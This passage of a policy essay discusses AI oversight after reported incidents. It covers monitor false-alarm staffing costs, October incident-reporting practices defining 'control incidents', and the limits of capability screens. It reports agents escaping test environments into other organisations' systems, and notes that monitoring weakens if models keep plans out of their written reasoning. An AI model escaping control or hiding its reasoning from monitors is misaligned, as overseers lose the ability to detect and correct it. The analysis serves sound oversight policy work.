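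The rule could require many staff. If a monitor raises 200 alarms a day and each takes the full 30 minutes to check, the checks take 100 hours, which is a day's work for 12 or 13 people. If nearly all the alarms are false, managers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, just as a developer with too many false alarms is tempted to raise the cut-off on its screen. Monitoring also works best when a model's plans appear in its written reasoning, and the model becomes harder to catch if they stop appearing there.

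#### The October practices

The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. By these definitions, the escapes that OpenAI overlooked before July would probably have counted as incidents or near-misses themselves.

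According to the National Law Review, a developer should restart after an incident only once it has checked that its improved controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of near-misses to the NSA and CAISI, which could be valuable because developers make similar mistakes. Anthropic's models also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, so an early warning from either company might have helped the other.

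The definition of an incident leaves out most misuse. If a criminal asks an agent to break into a hospital, or uses hidden instructions to trick somebody else's agent into doing it, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. The case therefore isn't a control incident, though developers may have other legal duties to report it.

The practices aren't binding, although the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. Companies may still be reluctant to volunteer information that could end up in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that number is even roughly right, a good reporting system could collect a great deal of evidence.

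Incident reports can show whether screens work, although they can't clear a new model before anyone has used it. If a model passes a hacking screen and then hacks somebody, the developer has found a false pass. Developers need such cases to estimate a screen's sensitivity, but waiting for incidents to supply them means waiting for harm to occur.

### What would still need a screen

Better access doesn't solve the scientific problems with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, adds that the results get less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents, which she calls "a mess". One of the researchers who investigated the July incident, in which many agents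 worked together, admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand what such groups are doing.

This counts against embedded evaluators and safety cases, but it counts at least as much against screens, which test a model more briefly and in fewer settings. Monitoring depends less on prediction, because a company can automatically halt a suspicious process without having predicted what its model would try.

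The more persuasive reason to expect screens to survive is that most of the new measures address a different danger. Since July, companies and officials have concentrated on models that act against instructions, and for that danger a low capability score exempts developers from fewer precautions than it used to. OpenAI, for instance, monitors internal tool use whatever a model scored. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen may need only a few conversations, which the developer may not recognise in time. The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the model could give that help, and a safety case, an auditor or an embedded evaluator would have to start with a test of what the model knows.
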